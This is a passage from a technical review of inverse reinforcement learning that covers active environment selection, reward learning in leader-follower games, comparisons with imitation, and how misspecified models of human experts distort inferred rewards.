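### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations from several environments can reduce reward ambiguity, but each one takes an expert's time, so the learner should choose carefully which to request. Amin and Singh studied this problem for exactly optimal experts with state-only rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study it for soft-optimal experts and rewards that are linear in known features, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

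Their learner has a fixed list of environments. In each round it picks one, sees a few expert trajectories and updates its estimate. It measures how informative an environment is by the curvature of the loss, given by the Hessian matrix from the theory of fast rates. This curvature is zero in directions such as potential shaping. The learner first visits every environment in turn for a while, then keeps choosing the one whose curvature is largest relative to the curvature accumulated so far.

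Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, the worst loss over the listed environments is of order $1/(nm)$, up to logarithmic factors. A longer list of environments lengthens the opening phase but does not change this rate. For an environment not on the list, the loss has a second term that does not shrink with more data. This term measures how strongly optimal behaviour in that environment depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

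An illustration of the method uses 100 random mazes of 49 cells. The learner without the opening phase needed 20 trajectories to match the accuracy of visiting mazes in rotation with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

### When the environment is another agent

In a game, the other players are part of each player's environment, and they can change their behaviour at any time. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it soft-optimally. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward in order to choose a better strategy.

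Suppose a ranger divides patrols equally between two sites, and a poacher visits each site half the time. Both sites are equally dangerous, so a poacher who doesn't care about patrols and one who fears them intensely would behave the same way, however long the ranger watches. If the ranger moves all patrols to one site, the indifferent poacher will still go there half the time and the fearful one will avoid it.

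Bergerault and colleagues construct a game and prove that, if the leader sticks to any single strategy while observing, no algorithm can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will fall below a fixed positive amount, even with unlimited observations. They call the missing property strategic identifiability, which requires only that the remaining ambiguity not affect the leader's choice.

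For each interaction, their algorithm chooses the leader strategy expected to be most informative. The loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ interactions, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $K$. But the guarantee requires an opening phase whose length grows exponentially with the scale of the follower's rewards relative to its randomness. Over 50 runs on a simulated anti-poaching game, the algorithm matched or beat its competitors, some of which could sample from an equilibrium that the researchers had computed for them.

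The rate is slower than in the single-agent problem because small errors lead to larger losses. An agent that plans for itself with an entropy bonus loses an amount proportional to the square of its error. The leader's loss can be proportional to the error itself, since slightly misjudging the follower can make the leader choose a quite different strategy.

### Planning again or copying

Theory leaves open how often a recovered reward works better than a copied policy when the environment changes. Villin and colleagues compared the two directly. They generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories, and tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. In some sets, all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in others the differences were uneven. The reported numbers are worst-case losses multiplied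 by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward from all ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment, planning again with its reward | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
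| Imitation made robust across several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse than copying the expert there. The reward from adversarial imitation did far worse still, as expected, because it tends to a constant once the learner matches the expert. Inferring a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments, and when those environments differed unevenly, the reward from rotation barely beat a clone of one expert.

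People who only want to imitate the expert can reply that they never aimed to reuse the reward. Their guarantee holds for the expert's own transitions, where Hao and colleagues grant that imitation performs well. Villin and colleagues similarly found that every method did about equally well on their ten environments when these all revealed the same facts about the reward. The table also supports a stronger claim than the imitators make, that a person with demonstrations from only one environment and no reason to believe the reward ignores actions seems better off copying the expert than planning again.

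The reply is weaker where several environments are available. In the first column, the reward learned from actively chosen environments gave a loss one fifth that of cloning. Some of that gain comes from the variety of the demonstrations, because robust imitation, which also uses several environments, achieved most of it without inferring a reward. In the second column, robust imitation did worse than cloning one expert, and only active choice of environments brought a large improvement.

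Villin and colleagues' simulated experts were exactly soft-optimal, with a temperature that the reward learners knew.

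## What identifiability results are worth when the model of the expert is wrong

The simulated experts in that comparison followed the assumed model exactly, but real people put things off, misjudge probabilities and act on information that nobody recorded. Under an identifiability theorem, only one reward is consistent with the behavior of an expert who follows the model. The strongest objection to settling identifiability first is that the method still returns a single reward when the real expert doesn't follow the model, and that reward may be wrong.

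### A model that fits almost any behaviour

Data from one environment cannot show that the model of the expert is wrong. Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward defined by its own log-probabilities. The model therefore fits an agent that acts from habit just as well as one that plans.

The softmax model has the same weakness. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is the softmax of some table $Q$, and $Q$ is the optimal action-value function for the reward $Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Exact optimality is no easier to refute, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward.

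In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut distinguish two kinds of misspecification. Statistical misspecification means that the fitted functions are too simple to represent the policy or its values, and the paper's error bounds account for this. Behavioural misspecification means that the expert does not choose as the model assumes. In that case the estimate still converges to a well-defined reward, but this may not be the reward the expert acts on, and more data only makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the expert's reward.

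### What more evidence can refute

A second environment makes the model testable, and counting shows by how much. Two policies contain $2S(A-1)$ independent numbers. A reward contains $SA$ numbers, of which behaviour can reveal at most $SA-1$, since an added constant never shows. If the two environments determine the reward up to a constant, the two policies must therefore satisfy

$$2S(A-1)-(SA-1)=S(A-2)+1$$

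conditions before any single reward can explain both. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 201 conditions on 600 numbers. Restricting the reward to depend on the state alone gives the same number of conditions in one environment, provided the reward is identifiable there. The two-state world has only one condition in either case.

Even data from one condition can show that a model of the expert is wrong. Suppose an agent in the two-state world has the true reward but wrongly believes, and goes on believing, that it can never leave $s_1$. At temperature 1 it picks both actions equally often in $s_1$ and stays in $s_2$ 67% of the time. An observer who assumes correct beliefs and a state-only reward infers a value gap between the states of 0 from the choices in $s_1$ and 1.41 from those in $s_2$. These contradict each other, so the observer can reject the model, but still can't tell whether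 the agent has false beliefs or dislikes moving out of $s_1$. An observer who let the reward depend on actions would have inferred the dislike and found no contradiction.

Other wrong models of the expert still fit all the observed behavior. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 picks the better action 71% of the time in both the original and the swapped world, and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 can find a reward that explains the behavior in both. That reward makes $s_2$ better than $s_1$ by 1.8 instead of 1, which is harmless here. The error is more serious for an agent that wants to be in $s_1$ but systematically prefers the worse action, because in every environment that anyone could build, it behaves like an agent that wants to be in $s_2$.

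### Which errors do no harm

Since no model of people will ever be exactly right, it matters which mistakes an observer can afford. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general answer. Let $f$ be the expert model that the observer assumes and $g$ the way the expert really behaves, both as functions from rewards to policies. With unlimited data, the observer sees $g(R^*)$ for the true reward $R^*$ and settles on some $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. They call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

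1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
2. The assumed model can produce every policy that the real expert can.
3. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the observer would succeed if the model were right.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies alike. Given the third condition, $f$ is robust to a different model $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some function $t$ that maps each reward to an equivalent one. If $g$ has this form and $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $f(R_1)=f(t(R_2))$, so $R_1$ is equivalent to $t(R_2)$ and hence to $R_2$. Conversely, if $f$ is robust to $g$, then by the second condition each $R$ has some $t(R)$ with $f(t(R))=g(R)$, and by the first condition $t(R)$ is equivalent to $R$.

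So the real expert may differ from the model only if it acts as the model would under a reward equivalent to its true one. This condition has the following consequences for the three standard models.

| Assumed model | Harmless if the user needs optimal policies | Harmless if the user needs the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Softmax over optimal action values | Any expert that plays every action and plays the optimal ones most often | A wrong temperature |
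| Soft-optimal | Any expert that acts as if soft-optimal for a reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong temperature |

The softmax model, combined with the weaker goal of recovering the optimal policy, tolerates the most error in the model of the expert. For example, if a driver takes the best action 90% of the time, whatever is at stake, a softmax observer still recovers the right optimal policy. But the observer also concludes that clipping a kerb is as bad as running a red light, because the driver does both equally often, and so misjudges every policy that makes one of these mistakes.

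The soft-optimal and softmax models of a noisy expert are not interchangeable either. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single option worth 1, and another to a room with three options worth 0.9 each. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal expert values the second room at $0.9+\log3\approx2.0$, and with a discount factor of 0.5 it picks the second door 62% of the time. An observer who assumes the softmax model would wrongly conclude that the second door is better.

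### Small errors in the discount factor and the transitions

These results treat a reward as either right or wrong. To measure how far apart two rewards are, Skalse and Abate use a distance that runs from 0 to 1. They remove shaping and redistribution from each reward, rescale what remains to length 1 and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse order. The worst-case loss is small, relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies, if and only if the distance is small.

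By this measure, even a small error in the discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward. They prove that any such error rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5, for any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes all three standard ones, and any environment where actions matter. A distance of 0.5 means that the stripped rewards point 60 degrees apart. The same result holds for errors in the transitions if the reward may depend on the next state.

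Their three-state case shows why. From $s_0$ an agent can go straight to $s_2$ or take a detour through $s_1$. Suppose the direct route has a reward of 1 and the detour has none, and the expert discounts at 0.90 while the observer assumes 0.95. The observer cannot rule out a reward of $28.5$ for the first leg of the detour and $-30$ for the second, because at 0.95 the detour's return is still $28.5-0.95\times30=0$. At 0.90 its return is $28.5-0.90\times30=1.5$, which is more than the direct route's.

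The distortion equals the gap between the discount factors times the amount shifted from one leg to the other. With a gap of 0.01, the choice changes only if the shifted amount exceeds 100 times the reward at stake. The theorem allows shifts of any size, so it describes a reward with huge hidden amounts that nearly cancel. The distortion is less of a concern for a user who can bound the rewards.

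The theorem on transitions also no longer applies under the plausible restriction that the reward depends only on the state and action, because redistribution then disappears. It therefore does not contradict the bound of Metelli and colleagues, who consider such rewards, keep them within a fixed range and find that small errors in the transitions shift each entry only slightly.

Moreover, an observer who infers the reward with a wrong model of the expert may be safe if they also plan with that model. By construction, $R_H$ under the assumed model and discount factor reproduces the expert's policy. In the three-state case, an agent that plans with the strange reward and a discount factor of 0.95 goes straight to $s_2$, as the expert does. Problems arise when somebody corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in a new environment, and such transfer is the main reason for wanting the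 reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous expert model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. A tiny reward and its negative both make a noisy expert act almost at random, so the two policies are nearly the same. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because a large shaping term can make a reward large without changing the policy.

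### Separating the reward from the irrationality

The agent that prefers the worse action is one case of a wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that maps rewards to policies and contains all the agent's rationality and bias. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Without restrictions on $p$, every reward fits, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because an unrestricted planner can respond to each environment in any way.

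The natural escape is to prefer simple explanations, and they show that this fails too. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and take the simplest pair that fits. A short program can run its planner on its reward to get $\pi$. From $\pi$, a few more lines produce any of these:

- a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$, with the zero reward;
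- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the agent's action and 0 for the others;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

All three are therefore about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. (Lazzati and Metelli compute the second reward as the centroid for an optimal expert.) If $-p$ is defined by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, the pair $(-p,-R)$ also produces the same behaviour as $(p,R)$ and adds only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity thus gives nearly equal weight to an agent that wants $R$ and one that wants $-R$ but acts as if it wanted $R$.

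The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, which most people would grant. It also relies on the unproved claim that the split a sensible person would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim by pointing to how much detail such a split needs. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as rational.

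People work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative because behaviour cannot supply them. Some of these assumptions would be weak. For example, assuming that people choose what they want more often than what they don't want already rules out the reversed agent. An identifiability theorem makes a far stronger assumption because it fixes the planner completely. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not affect the theorem's mathematics, but no amount of behaviour alone can justify the theorem's assumption about the planner.

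Another reply is to learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, in an easy setting where they had access to some of the rewards. Learning the biases improved the results a little, but using a neural network as the planner worsened them by much more. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better.

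Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating irrational people as noisily rational could make the inference so poor that the observer would have done better to keep the prior. But when they modelled the irrationality correctly, irrational people revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did in three domains, because their behaviour varied more with the reward. This gain depends on knowing the bias, which, by the impossibility result, can't be learned from behaviour alone.

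### Beliefs, patience and missing records

Even a perfectly rational person can mislead the observer. According to Rawat and Rust's review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists and IRL researchers infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions lead to. The observer therefore doesn't know the reward, the believed transitions or the discount factor. Whatever the observer assumes about the last two, the formula for soft-optimal experts returns rewards that explain the policy. For example, a patient who skips a pill may dislike its side effects, doubt that it works or care little about next year.

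Well-chosen experiments can separate some of these. An observer can offer a soft-optimal agent one-off choices to give up reward $c$ now for a reward $b$ that arrives after $t$ steps, with nothing to decide in between. The log-odds of accepting are $(\gamma^t b-c)/\lambda$. Each extra step of delay lowers them by $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step did, so the log-odds at three consecutive delays determine $\gamma$ even if the observer does not know $b$, $c$ or $\lambda$.

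A fourth delay makes it possible to test whether the agent discounts exponentially. If the agent weighs a benefit by $1/(1+t)$, a form of hyperbolic discounting, the weight drops by $1/6$, $1/12$ and $1/20$ between delays of one, two, three and four steps. The ratio of each drop to the previous one rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so no constant $\gamma$ fits. This matters because, as Skalse and Abate note, a large body of behavioural research finds that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting, which all three standard models use.

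The experiment still doesn't separate patience from trust. An agent that doesn't discount, but believes the payment has a 10% risk of being cancelled at each step, chooses exactly like a trusting agent with $\gamma=0.9$. Telling them apart would require information about their beliefs, which could come from asking them.

The distinction matters most where nobody can check the forecast against the past. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the world's highest and have hardly varied. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences for cars and simulated other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast depends on the assumed beliefs and patience as much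 as on the estimated preferences.

Missing records cause a different error. The private shocks in the economists' standard model are independent from one step to the next, but many factors missing from real records persist across steps.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who always prescribe treatment A for low blood pressure, which a quarter of patients have, and treatment B otherwise. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors err a quarter of the time. With a temperature of 1, the inferred reward for B exceeds that for A by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A planner that used this reward would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

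The data fit careless doctors and incomplete records equally well, and Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors. They then look for the least extra information that would make the recorded actions look optimal. Each patient's record $n$ gets a hidden adjustment $z_n$ to a shared reward, and the method solves

$$\min_{z,\theta}\;\sum_n\|z_n\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\|\le\zeta,$$

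where $x_{nt}$ is what the record contains at step $t$, $a_{nt}$ the action taken, $\theta$ the parameters of the shared reward and $\zeta$ the mismatch allowed. In practice they first fit the shared reward without any adjustments and then freeze it, so that the adjustments explain only what the records cannot. In their experiments, the adjustments grew with the amount of information removed, and ignored the removal of features that did not matter. The result measures how much might be missing, not what it was.

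### Whether the other approaches fare better

Imitation has the clearest advantage, because its bounds hold regardless of why the expert errs. But they require the reward to depend only on what the learner can observe. Suppose doctors use blood pressure to treat every patient correctly, giving A to a quarter of them and B to the rest. An imitator that can't see blood pressure prescribes A to a random quarter and treats only 62.5% of patients correctly. Maximizing the crude inferred reward does better here, because it gives everyone B, which is right for 75%.

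Computing the feasible set avoids having to choose one reward, but it still requires a model of the expert. Suppose an exactly optimal expert with a discount factor of 0.90 declines an action that gives a reward of −9.2 now and 10 one step later, since $0.90\times10-9.2=-0.2$. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 calculates that, under the true reward, the action would gain 0.3. The expert therefore appears suboptimal under the true reward, and the feasible set excludes it. More data will not restore the true reward, and intersecting the set with constraints from other demonstrators can only remove more rewards. If the observer uses this set to make a worst-case decision, the resulting bound on the loss does not cover the true reward.

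Scoring rewards is less strict. The true reward in this example has a score of 0.3 on the compatibility measure of Lazzati and colleagues, so any threshold of at least 0.3 admits it. The threshold allows for error in the expert model, as do the declared bounds on suboptimality that Poiani and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use. A larger allowance also admits more wrong rewards.

Normalising the reward does not correct for a wrong model of the expert. Comparisons between policies are the same under every normalisation, but they still depend on the expert model used to infer rewards from choice frequencies. For the driver who makes all mistakes equally often, every normalisation gives the same wrong comparison between hitting a kerb and running a red light.
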